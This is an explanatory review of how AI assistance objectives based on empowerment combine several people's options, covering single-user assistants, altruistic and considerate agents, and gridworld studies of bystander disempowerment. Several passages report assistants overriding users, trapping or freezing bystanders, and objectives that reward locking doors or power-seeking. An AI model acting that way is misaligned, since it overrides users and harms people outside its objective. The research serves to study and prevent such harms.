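# Aggregating empowerment across several people in AI assistance objectives

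## Empowerment and choice: measuring what a person can bring about

An assistance objective is the quantity that an AI agent maximizes when its job is to help someone. Most such objectives begin with an estimate of what the person wants. In a smaller line of research, the assistant works without this estimate and tries to preserve or expand what the person can bring about, regardless of how the person uses that ability. The standard measure of this ability is empowerment, a quantity from information theory expressed in bits. Nearly all of this research studies one assistant helping one person. An assistant whose actions affect several people also needs a rule for combining their empowerment into one score. Some rules allow the assistant to sacrifice a few people's options for the sake of the rest, while others can rule out every useful action, so that the assistant does nothing.

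*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move the objects and let the person walk. To carry the person to the right place, the robot has to know where they are going, but a clear hallway is useful whether they are going to the far end, to a side room, or nowhere in particular.

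The better-known approach is to infer the person's goal. In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a human and a robot maximize the same reward function, but only the human knows it, and the robot must learn it from the human's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that this requires a true utility function to exist and to be identifiable through interaction. Du and colleagues raise the practical concerns that people may not act as the robot's model of them assumes and that the true goal may not be among the robot's candidates. An empowerment objective avoids these problems because it ignores the person's goal, even when that goal is obvious.

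### Information and control

A state is a full description of where the people, the assistant and the movable objects are at one moment. An action is something a person or the assistant can do in a state, such as stepping left or opening a door. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is, roughly, the average number of yes-or-no questions that someone would need to ask to find out the value of an unknown quantity, and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely rooms have 2, and a foregone conclusion has 0. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another. Let A stand for a person's actions and S for the state some steps later. Then

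I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the entropy of the later state and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once an observer knows the actions. If the later state would have been the same whatever the person did, the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if the later state is random and the actions make no difference to the odds.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, turned this into a measure of control. They had animals and artificial organisms in mind, and wanted one general utility function in place of many made to measure. From the theory of communication they took the idea of channel capacity: the most information that a sender can get through a noisy line, given the best possible choice of signals. In their model the sender and the receiver are the same agent. Its next n actions are the signal, and what its sensors register n steps later is the message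 received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max I(A; S), with the maximum over all probability distributions of the action sequence.

Their companion paper of the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, notes that an agent with a hundred actions and only one perceivable result has no control. Their motto for the measure was "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

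Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors, each of which reliably opens onto a different room. If the person picks a door at random, the entropy of the later state is 2 bits. Knowing which door was picked removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the choice and the later state is 2 bits. No other way of picking can exceed this, because four outcomes cannot have an entropy above 2 bits, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. If all four doors lead to the same room instead, the person has as many actions as before, but the later state is certain in advance and empowerment is 0. Du and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot operates four doors. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the right two.

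Unreliable doors give a person surprisingly little empowerment. Suppose there are two doors and two rooms, and each door leads to the wrong room one time in four. The person still reaches the intended room three times in four, but the capacity is only 0.19 bits.

Bits are easier to picture as an option count, which is two to the power of the number of bits. The hall with four rooms has an option count of 4. The hall with one room has an option count of 1, because the only option is what will happen anyway, and the unreliable doors give a count of 1.14. Heitzig and Potham's measure, goal-attainment power, counts goals where empowerment counts states, but it uses the same scale, so a person who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. Each doubling adds one bit, so going from one option to two counts for as much as going from 512 to 1,024. This is harmless when there is one person,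 but it becomes a serious issue when different people's bits are added together.

Empowerment also depends on what the modeller counts as an outcome. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless grid where it could stay put or step to one of four neighbouring cells. If moves are reliable, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. It can reach 5 cells after one step, 13 after two, and 61 after five, which gives a five-step empowerment of 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some routes and lowers five-step empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. A nearby box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up. This gain disappears if the agent's sensors do not register the box. Three years later, in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin and colleagues accordingly described empowerment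 as the options both available and visible to the organism.

For an assistant, this means somebody has to decide on the person's behalf which features of the world matter and how many steps ahead to look. With several people, somebody has to make these decisions for each person, and if the decisions differ between two people, their empowerment in bits is hard to compare.

### What people could do and what they do

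The maximum in the definition scores a state and does not predict what the agent will do there. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, that the distribution of actions that achieves the capacity differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent follows. Salge and Polani (2017) give the example of a cliff in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. An agent may prefer a place from which it could jump off, because jumping is one more thing it could do, even if it never jumps.

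*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats the maximizing behaviour the same way when the agent is a human. It lets each action depend on what the person has observed so far, whereas Klyubin and colleagues fixed the whole sequence in advance. This change makes sense for people, who can usually observe their surroundings before choosing their next action.

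Effective empowerment drops the maximum. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) compute the mutual information between a person's action and a later state under the person's actual behavior, and sum it over time, discounting the future. They use actual behavior because observing people provides samples of what they do, but not of what they might have done under a better policy.

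The two measures can differ greatly. In the hall with four rooms, someone who always takes the first door has an empowerment of 2 bits and an effective empowerment of 0. Someone who divides their visits equally between the first two doors has 1 bit of effective empowerment. A person of fixed habits therefore has the same effective empowerment as a prisoner, and an assistant could raise the score by making the person less predictable without giving them any new options.

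Even specialists can confuse empowerment with effective empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) defines effective empowerment as the mutual information between an agent's next H actions, for a fixed H, and the state that follows them. It compares two agents in locked rooms, only one of whom has a key, and says the one with the key has more effective empowerment even if it chooses to stay inside. That is true of empowerment, but under the paper's formula a key that its owner never uses adds nothing. The distinction matters for anyone who wants an assistant to protect options that people hold in reserve, such as a fire exit.

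Another family of measures, called choice, leaves out the person's actions and uses only the number or the entropy of the states that the person will reach.

### Empowerment as an objective for one person

Salge and Polani proposed that a robot should choose actions that maximize a human's empowerment. They offered this as a rough substitute for Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human. A robot cannot apply that law without understanding what "harm" means. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars a person's way. The beam cannot hurt the robot, and the robot's body can block it. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference. These results required no programmed rule about lasers, but a simulation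 like this shows only that the idea can work in a small world with an accurate model.

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference in a gridworld where a simulated person tries to reach a goal and the assistant, which cannot see the goal, moves blocks out of the way. They ran 100 trials with the person boxed in at the centre of the grid. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, succeeded every time and needed 2.57 steps on average. It succeeded in 50% of trials when every cell was a candidate, and in 55% when the true goal was not among its two candidates. In the failed trials, the assistant put a block on the true goal and the person stopped beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence of where they wanted to go. The empowerment assistant always succeeded but took 4.8 steps, so empowerment is slower where the goal is easy to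 infer.

The researchers also ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft using small thrusters. An AI copilot could override the player's controls. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one whose reward included a bonus for the player's empowerment. This result supports only limited conclusions about empowerment, because the bonus was a small supplement to a reward for landing and used a proxy for empowerment, the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random simulated flights. An assistant that maximizes options also has a reason to prevent landing, because landing uses options up. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

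Myers and colleagues made effective empowerment practical in larger settings by training neural networks to estimate it. They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human trained to imitate human play. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant earned an average score of 91, compared with 69 for one that acted at random, 39 for one that inferred the human's reward, and 5 for one that used Du and colleagues' stand-in for empowerment. So two objectives that are both called empowerment can produce very different help.

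They also proved that, over long horizons, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on a person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, which isn't true of people's aims. They give a counterexample themselves. A family that has a child loses many options for travel, but nobody wants an assistant to hinder people from having children for that reason.

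The most developed recent application is a coding assistant, described in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). The assistant trains on programs that people have written. At a random point in a program, a language model estimates how predictable the continuation is, and the assistant learns to produce the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. It therefore learns to write the boilerplate and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a strong baseline, and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The method is less closely tied to empowerment than the earlier work, because it computes an approximate upper bound on the empowerment of a completion, and only under certain assumptions. The study is therefore better evidence for stopping at decision points than for maximizing channel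 capacity.

Other work on language models uses empowerment without making it an assistant's objective. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how much control the AI agents themselves have, as an indicator of their ability. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in chatbot use. It found that a standard preference model, which scores answers during training, sometimes favoured answers that could disempower users when better ones were available. The paper recommends building empowerment into that score.

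### From one person to several

The coding assistant serves one programmer, and the copilot serves one player. Yang and colleagues say that earlier assistance work of this kind either involves only an assistant and a single user or treats the user and bystander as adversaries. Heitzig and Potham likewise say that the empowerment literature does not address how to aggregate across several humans, which their own proposal is meant to do.

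Myers and colleagues assume a single human, but note that their objective could also be read as maximizing the empowerment of everyone other than the assistant. If those people are treated as one composite agent, the score does not register how empowerment is divided among them. For example, if two people can each choose among four rooms, together they can produce sixteen outcomes, which makes 4 bits. If one of them can instead choose among sixteen rooms while the other is locked in one, the composite agent still has 4 bits. Myers and colleagues warn that, because power has been distributed unequally in the past, practitioners must take care over whose empowerment they maximize.

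To track each person's empowerment separately, the assistant needs a value for each person, which is harder to calculate when people interact. The result of one person's action can depend on what others do, as when someone tries to open a door while another person leans against it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) states that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

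Suppose, though, that we know how to compute each person's empowerment, and let E₁, …, Eₙ be the values for n people in the state that would follow one of the assistant's actions. One action leaves two people with 2 bits each, while another leaves the first person with 5 bits and the second with none. Empowerment is defined for each person separately, and the two people's values rank these outcomes differently. What single number, computed from E₁, …, Eₙ, should the assistant maximize?

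## Altruistic agents that widen another agent's choices

To combine several people's empowerment, an assistant first needs to estimate the empowerment of someone else, whose behaviour it doesn't control. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a way to do this in simulations with two kinds of agent. The leader has a goal and already knows how to pursue it. The altruistic agent, which is the assistant here, doesn't know the leader's goal and has no task of its own. Its reward is an estimate of how much choice the leader has.

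The leader's policy stays fixed while the assistant learns by trial and error. If C(s) is the leader's choice in state s, the assistant looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of

C(s₀) + γC(s₁) + γ²C(s₂) + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The assistant can therefore walk to a switch and gain nothing on the way, because the open door will raise the leader's choice afterwards.

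### Three measures of choice

Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader could reach after n steps. It is easy to interpret, but counting the states is infeasible in a large or continuous world. It also gives equal weight to a state the leader reaches once in a million attempts and one it reaches half the time.

Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps. Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible states, and it equals that logarithm only when the states are equally likely. Entropic choice is therefore a lower bound on the logarithm of discrete choice, and the assistant can estimate it from samples.

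Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. It takes the least computation, but it matches one-step entropic choice only if different actions lead to different states. In the hall with four doors, a leader that picks a door at random has a discrete choice of 4, and its entropic and immediate choice are both 2 bits. If all four doors open onto the same room, discrete choice falls to 1 and entropic choice to 0, but immediate choice stays at 2 bits.

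The horizon n matters too. A short horizon makes a long corridor one cell wide look only slightly worse than open space. From the middle of the corridor, an agent can reach 3 cells in one step and 11 in five, compared with 5 and 61 on Klyubin and colleagues' open grid. If a door is five steps from the leader and n is 3, opening it makes no difference to the leader's choice until the leader comes closer.

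### Keeping the assistant out of the score

The world state includes both the assistant's position and the leader's, so an assistant that maximizes the entropy of the whole state can earn reward by moving at random. Suppose the assistant can either stand on a switch that lets the leader enter any of four rooms, which gives 2 bits, or leave the leader locked in and wander among eight cells, which gives 3 bits. Wandering scores higher under the simple version of entropic choice.

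Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition entropic choice on the assistant's own actions over the same n steps:

H(S | A_assistant) = H(S, A_assistant) − H(A_assistant).

Here H(S, A_assistant) is the joint entropy of the later state and the assistant's actions. Wandering now scores 0 bits because the assistant's moves fully determine where it ends up. Standing on the switch still scores 2 bits.

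The correction removes only the assistant's randomness. If a moving platform carries the leader into one of four rooms at random, the leader still has 2 bits of entropic choice but no empowerment. In a world with no chance events and no third agent, the conditioned measure equals the leader's effective empowerment over n steps, because the leader's actions are the only remaining source of uncertainty.

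### Why observation is enough

The assistant can estimate entropic choice by watching where the leader goes from a given state, without knowing the leader's goal or seeing its actions. Estimating immediate choice requires the leader's action probabilities, which the assistant can also learn by watching.

Myers and colleagues noted that an assistant can't estimate a leader's empowerment just by watching, because watching doesn't show what the leader could have done instead. To learn that, the assistant would need a model of the world or the power to make the leader experiment.

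Entropic choice therefore has the same weakness as effective empowerment, in that it gives little weight to options the leader rarely uses. Suppose a determined leader in the hall takes the first door 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Its entropic choice is 0.24 bits, and that of an erratic leader in the same hall is 2 bits. If the assistant opens four more doors, each as attractive to the determined leader as its three rarely used ones, the determined leader gains 0.30 bits and the erratic leader gains 1 bit. An assistant that added up the two leaders' entropic choice would open doors for the erratic one first.

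An assistant that maximizes entropic choice could also be rewarded for locking the one door that the determined leader wants. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader is more likely to take better actions but doesn't always take the best one. On the standard formula for such a leader, locking the first door, which it wants, leaves the relative odds of the other three unchanged, so the leader divides its visits equally among them. Its entropic choice rises from 0.24 to 1.58 bits. Discrete choice would fall from 4 to 3 and empowerment from 2 to 1.58 bits, so an assistant that maximized either would leave the door open.

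### Tests in simulation

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the method in three kinds of environment, chosen so that the leader needs help to succeed. The simplest are small grids, one with a door and one with a dead end. In the door grid, the leader moves at random and cannot open the door, but the assistant can and learns to do so.

In a larger foraging game, two agents can collect an apple only if they stand on different sides of it at the same time. The researchers trained a pair of agents on a shared reward for apples, kept one as the leader, and replaced the other with an altruistic agent that received no reward for apples. The third environment is a game of tag in continuous space, where trained pursuers try to catch the leader and altruistic agents have to keep the pursuers away.

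The altruistic agents performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. This is a strong result for an assistant that doesn't know the goal. The cases where it did better probably don't show that choice is a better aim than the leader's success, because an agent rewarded for apples or escapes may wait a long time for useful feedback, whereas a reward for choice changes from step to step and is easier to learn from. The environments also suit the method, since a leader that is locked in or chased needs room to move. None of the tasks resembles the hall in which a determined leader ignores three doors. The experiments show that widening choice can help simulated leaders, but they don't include people.

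### Does instrumental convergence justify the method?

Giving a leader more choice should help it even when its goal is unknown, if most goals are easier to reach with more options. This is a form of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying active or acquiring resources. Franzmeyer and colleagues appeal to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021), which proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep more options available. The proof covers a single agent in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions.

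Suppose an assistant can open either a door to three rooms or a door to one, and the leader wants to reach one of the four rooms. If the assistant has no idea which, opening the door to three rooms lets the leader reach the right room in three of the four possible cases. A leader who wants the fourth room gains nothing from this choice, even if that door leads to a hundred rooms instead of three.

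The argument therefore supports the method for a single competent leader whose goal is almost unknown to the assistant. Even then, it better supports measuring discrete choice over a long horizon, which is close to what the theorem covers: the options available to an agent that acts optimally. The theorem gives no reason to raise the entropy of the leader's actions, which can conflict with increasing the leader's options, as in the locked door example. "Most reward functions" is also a count of mathematical possibilities, and people's goals aren't a random sample of them.

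The argument is much less useful when an assistant helps several people. It gives each of them a reason to want more options, but it provides no way to weigh one person's options against another's. If options are useful for nearly every goal, people also have reason to compete for them, so the argument implies that an assistant harms most other people when it takes their options and gives them to the leader.

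Franzmeyer and colleagues ran one test with two leaders, in an appendix, but they don't state how they combined the leaders' choices. Their estimates use the state of the whole system. If the entropy covers both leaders' positions together, it combines their choices without an explicit rule. When the leaders move independently, the joint entropy is the sum of their separate entropies, so a large gain for one can make up for confining the other. When they always walk together, the joint entropy is less than the sum. Each might have 2 bits, but the pair would also have only 2, because knowing one leader's position is enough to know the other's. If they began to move independently, the joint entropy would rise to 4 bits, so an assistant with this objective would have a reason to separate two friends.

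### An agent that considers those who come after it

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, use explicit rules for several agents. Their agent has its own task and could make life harder for others while completing it. In their example, students share a kitchen. The agent cooks first and leaves, and then others use the kitchen, each following a fixed policy. The agent should learn to leave the kitchen in a state that suits them.

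Let r₁ be the agent's reward for its own task. At every step before the last, it receives α₁r₁. At the last step, it receives

α₁r₁ + γα₂F(s′),

where s′ is the state in which it leaves the world and F(s′) measures how good that state is for those who come next. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients", which set the weight of the agent's own task and of everyone else's prospects. With α₂ = 0 the agent is selfish, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores its own reward.

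To compute F, the agent uses value functions. A value function V gives the total reward that someone can expect from each state, under the policy that this person follows. The agent may not know who will come next or what they will want, so it has a list of possible value functions with a probability P(V) for each. Alamdari and colleagues define F in three ways:

- expected value: Σ P(V) · V(s′)
- worst case: the lowest V(s′) among the value functions with positive probability
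- no credit for gains: Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state in which the agent found the world.

The value functions on the list can belong to different people or be guesses about one person, and the formula is the same in both cases. One person in ten needing the salt has the same effect on expected value as a 10% chance that a single person needs it. The worst-case rule is cautious when the list describes one person whose values are uncertain, and it gives priority to the worst-off when the list describes several people.

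An experiment with a doll compares the three rules. Six agents have entry points around a grid, and each wants to play with the doll and exit the way it came in. Agent 1 goes first and decides where to leave the doll, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10. Under the expected-value rule, it leaves the doll as close as possible to most of the others. Under the worst-case rule, it minimizes the distance to the farthest agent. Under the rule that gives no credit for gains, it leaves the doll where it was, a small example of gridlock in which the loss to agent 6 blocks a move that would help several others.

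Under the third rule, a gain to one person can't compensate for a loss to another, but the agent's own reward still can. The agent will accept the loss if its task is valuable enough or α₂ is low enough.

### What consideration costs

The kitchen experiments test whether the agent needs to know what other people can do. Alamdari and colleagues compared their expected-value agent, with both coefficients set to 1, to a selfish agent and to one based on earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues. The Krakovna-style agent also prepares for future tasks, but it assumes it will do them itself.

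When the selfish agent made a salad, it left the fridge open and the remaining food spoiled, so the next agent could not finish its task. The other two agents, the Krakovna-style agent and the considerate agent, each took one extra step to close the door. When the next agent had a peanut allergy, the Krakovna-style agent took one step to do ordinary cleaning, which would have been enough for itself but left the kitchen unusable for the next agent. The considerate agent took two steps to disinfect it. In another test, the acting agent was tall and the next one was short. The Krakovna-style agent put the salt on the top shelf, which added a step for the next agent, while the considerate agent put it within reach. When the next agent wanted to bake cookies, both agents turned the oven on before leaving, which took them one step and saved the next agent two.

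An assistant that measures a person's empowerment by its own abilities would wrongly count a staircase as a route for someone in a wheelchair.

A second set of experiments varied α₂ in a grid where two agents, one after the other, have to fetch wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory in order to make a box. With α₂ = 0, the first agent leaves with the key. With a low positive value, it returns the key on its way out, which reduces its own reward only slightly and helps the second agent greatly. At higher values, it also carries extra materials to the factory, which reduces its own reward by more than it increases the other agent's, so the average reward falls. This happens because, with α₁ = α₂ = 1 and no discounting, the first agent maximizes the sum of the two agents' rewards, so no other value of α₂ can produce a larger sum.

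In a preprint a year earlier, also titled *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also ran a version in which both agents act at the same time. The second agent's reward now enters at every step, and that agent still follows a fixed policy. They found three patterns of behaviour:

| Caring coefficient α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's total reward | Second agent's total reward |
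|---|---|---:|---:|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| between 0.011 and 1 | uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second agent 90 better off, so it is worthwhile when 90α₂ exceeds 1. Letting the second agent go first moves 8 from the first agent to the second without changing the sum. The coefficient α₂ therefore determines both whether the first agent avoids a large, needless loss and who goes first.

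### Counting what others are able to do

One version of the method comes closer to empowerment. Alamdari and colleagues give the agent a list of skills that others may want to use, instead of value functions. Each skill has a set of states where it can start, and F is the probability that the next skill needed can start from s′. If all the skills are equally likely to be needed, F is proportional to the number that can start from s′.

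In their example, five agents may later need a key to collect a package. The first agent can leave the key in Room 1, which only two of them can enter, in Room 2, which all but agent E can enter, or in a common area, which is farther away but open to all five. It chooses Room 1 when α₂ = 1, Room 2 when α₂ = 5, and the common area when α₂ = 25. Each agent's access has the same weight, a fifth of α₂, so when α₂ = 5 the first agent would walk only one extra step to give E access. The common area is more than one extra step away, so E goes without.

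Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea to planning in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. They define negative side effects by their impact on other agents' agency, and compute plans that minimize these side effects.

### How this differs from pure altruism

The altruistic agent of Franzmeyer and colleagues has no task except helping, so it never has to weigh the leader's choice against a goal of its own. The considerate agent makes this trade-off constantly, and α₂ sets the balance. It also needs much more information, because every version except the one based on skills requires a distribution over what other people value. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't addressed how to obtain a realistic one. If the distribution is wrong, the agent may do harm while trying to be considerate.

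Value functions have the advantage of leaving out things that nobody cares about. Alamdari and colleagues object that an abstract measure such as empowerment may depend on features of the world that people have no interest in controlling. The objection also applies to the choice measure, which counts every reachable state, whether or not anyone wants to be in it.

Because F counts only at the end, the considerate agent may also have a reason never to finish, since it can postpone a penalty in the final state by continuing to work. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen under the expected-value rule if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is sure to finish from any state. An endless task then has a total reward of negative infinity, which is worse than any finite penalty. The proof doesn't apply if there is discounting or if the task is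 rewarding in itself.

Rewards are also hard to compare between people, because one person's may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 1,000. Alamdari and colleagues allow a separate coefficient αᵢ for each agent and suggest that these might correct for scale, but concede that suitable coefficients may be hard to find. The preprint also contains a rule that rewards the agent according to the lowest αᵢVᵢ, where Vᵢ is agent i's expected value. Under this rule, raising a coefficient can have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose two people have values of 10 and 15. With both coefficients set to 1, the reward depends on the first person's value. If the designer doubles the first person's coefficient to show greater concern, that person's number becomes 20, and the reward depends on the second person's value instead. When the values are negative, as they are in most of these experiments,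 raising a coefficient does work as intended.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) presents this approach as a way to build AI agents that take account of people with different values. Giving each agent its own coefficient makes this possible, but someone has to choose the coefficients. In the paper's last gridworld experiment, three agents walk to the same exit, one after another, and the shortest path crosses agent 2's garden. Agent 2 loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1. If it gives agent 2 a coefficient of 0, it tramples the garden. With a coefficient of 1 it walks around the garden, and with 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because a single trespass by agent 3 would count as a loss of 200. The fence forces agent 3 to take the longer path.

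## How helping one person can disempower a bystander

In the garden example, the acting agent tramples agent 2's garden when it gives agent 2 a coefficient of 0. An assistant built for a single user implicitly gives everyone else a coefficient of 0 too. A bystander is a person who shares the environment with the user but does not appear in the objective. Under this objective, the assistant has no reason to seek to harm a bystander, but it also has no reason to avoid an action that helps the user and happens to cause harm.

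Homes are an obvious place for assistance to disempower a bystander. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in a one-paragraph conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, that assistive technology for a person in care often has caregivers and family members around it. Their full paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, posted in November 2025, demonstrated the effect in hand-designed gridworlds. It tested only objectives that ignore the user's goal, and left the conditions for disempowerment to future work. The later version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, with Zhang as a fourth author, adds a formal account of bystander disempowerment, several hundred generated layouts and a comparison with goal inference.

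### Measuring the bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues measure the loss over a whole run. Let V_B(π) be the bystander's expected empowerment, summed over the run with discount factor γ, when the assistant follows policy π. Franzmeyer and colleagues used the same kind of sum for the leader's choice. The bystander's disempowerment is then

D(π) = V_B(π_ref) − V_B(π),

where π_ref is the policy of a reference assistant. If D is positive, the bystander has less empowerment over the run than they would have had with the reference assistant in the same place.

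Suppose a bystander would have 2 bits of empowerment at every step with the reference assistant. One assistant permanently halves this to 1 bit. Another removes all the bystander's options for four steps and then restores them. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted loss is 10 bits for the permanent change and 6.9 bits for the temporary one. With γ = 0.5, the losses are 2 bits and 3.75 bits, so the temporary change is worse. The discount factor therefore determines whether a short confinement counts as worse than a lasting restriction, and an engineer may have chosen it only because it made training stable.

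The formula for D omits the user's gain, so D has the same value whether the assistant blocked the bystander to rescue the user or to save the user a single step. It also omits the bystander's goal, so D can be large even when the bystander loses options they would never have used. An empowerment framework counts such options intentionally, since they may matter later.

The first version counted a layout as disempowering if the user's empowerment was higher, and the bystander's lower, in the last five rounds of the assistant's training than in the first five. In effect, its baseline was the assistant's own behaviour before it had learned much. The later definition states its baseline explicitly, so it is easier to judge whether that baseline is a good one.

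### From single actions to a lasting loss

A local trade-off action increases the user's empowerment but reduces the bystander's. For example, the assistant might push a box out of the user's path and into the bystander's. One such action needn't disempower the bystander over the whole run, because the assistant may clear the bystander's path two steps later.

Theorem 4.3 shows, roughly, that an assistant that systematically chooses local trade-offs disempowers the bystander overall, provided that its other effects offset only a bounded part of the damage. Let L be the discounted loss from the trade-offs, and let G be the bystander's total gain from the assistant at other times. The bystander's net loss is then D = L − G. If L is 6 bits and G is at most 4 bits, the bystander loses at least 2 bits.

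The bounded-offset assumption already contains much of the conclusion. If the gains are too small to make up for the losses, a net loss follows by subtraction, whether we are counting money or bits. The other premise, that the assistant keeps choosing trade-offs, also has to be established for each objective and environment. The theorem doesn't show that an assistant trained to empower a user will behave this way. It is useful mainly because it separates how often the assistant makes such trades from whether it later makes up for them, and an experiment can check both.

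The assumption is more plausible in the special case of a bottleneck, a passage that only one person or robot can use at a time and that people need to get from one part of the environment to another. Suppose a bystander is in a dead end of three cells, and the only way out leads to six more cells within reach. The bystander has log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of empowerment when the way out is open and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits when a box blocks it. While the box stays there, nothing the assistant does elsewhere on the grid can restore access to those six cells, which limits how much it can offset the bystander's loss. The assistant could still remove the box, so the special case also depends on its having no reason to do so.

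An assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment often has no reason to avoid restricting a bystander. In one of the first version's grids, the assistant pushes a box along a hallway to free the user, who starts in a corner, and leaves the bystander trapped in the hallway. It could have pulled the box back, but never did. Yang and colleagues note that stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user equally, so the bystander didn't have to lose for the user to gain. Both actions were equally good under the objective, and the assistant happened to learn the one that trapped the bystander.

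### The Disempower-Grid experiments

To find out how common this is, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small gridworlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant and movable boxes. Each simulated person receives a reward for reaching their own goal, and neither person's reward depends on the other's. The main experiment uses 400 generated layouts on 5×5 grids, spread over four conditions that differ in what the assistant can do. The assistant computes empowerment over three steps.

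In two of the conditions, the assistant has a body and can move only boxes next to it. In one it can push and pull, and in the other it can only push, so a box pushed into a corner may stay there for good. In the third condition, the assistant has no body and can move any box on the grid to a neighbouring free cell. In the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander, who then cannot act for several steps.

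The researchers trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They trained the simulated people first, then kept those policies fixed while training the assistant. They compared an assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment with one that infers the user's goal and helps them reach it. The reference was an assistant that acts at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

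| What the assistant can do | Empowerment objective | Goal inference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Move only the boxes next to it (two conditions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rate is higher for goal inference in all four conditions, averaging 66% compared with 39% for empowerment. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, since a rate near 50% measured on 100 layouts has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points. The two objectives are therefore hard to tell apart when the assistant can move only adjacent boxes, and the drop from 31% to 27% could easily be due to chance. The gaps between the objectives in the last two conditions are much too large for that.

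The later experiment changes the lesson of the first version. In that version, Yang and colleagues concluded that their results challenged the assumption that objectives which ignore goals are inherently safer than objectives which pursue them. That was a fair warning, but they had no goal-directed assistant to compare with. When the later experiment included one, the empowerment assistant did less harm, although it still disempowered the bystander in more than a quarter of layouts. Neither objective takes the bystander into account, and knowing what the user wants did not correct this.

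The percentages are the share of layouts in which the bystander loses empowerment, and they don't measure how much is lost. An assistant that slightly disempowers the bystander in most layouts would have a worse rate than one that imprisons them in a few.

The first version reports a higher figure, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is either. It tests 110 variations of one hand-made grid, moving the keys and goals but keeping the walls, boxes and starting positions the same. The empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, a goal in the hallway prevented the assistant from pushing the box into the blocking position. The effect therefore persists across most changes to the keys and goals. This is much weaker evidence about other floor plans, since all 110 variations had the same hallway and the same user in a corner. Generated layouts are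 a better test, but their rates still depend on the program that generates them, and a program that drew wider hallways would presumably produce lower rates.

### How the bystander loses options

The assistants disempowered bystanders in four ways. The simplest was to stand on the bystander's goal. This can keep the bystander from reaching the goal while barely reducing their empowerment. On an empty 5×5 grid, a bystander in the centre who can stay put or step in four directions can reach 21 cells in three steps. If the assistant occupies one of these at the edge, where it blocks no route to any other, 20 are left, and empowerment falls from 4.39 to 4.32 bits. Empowerment here depends only on the number of reachable cells, so the drop is just as small if the occupied cell is the only one the bystander wants to reach.

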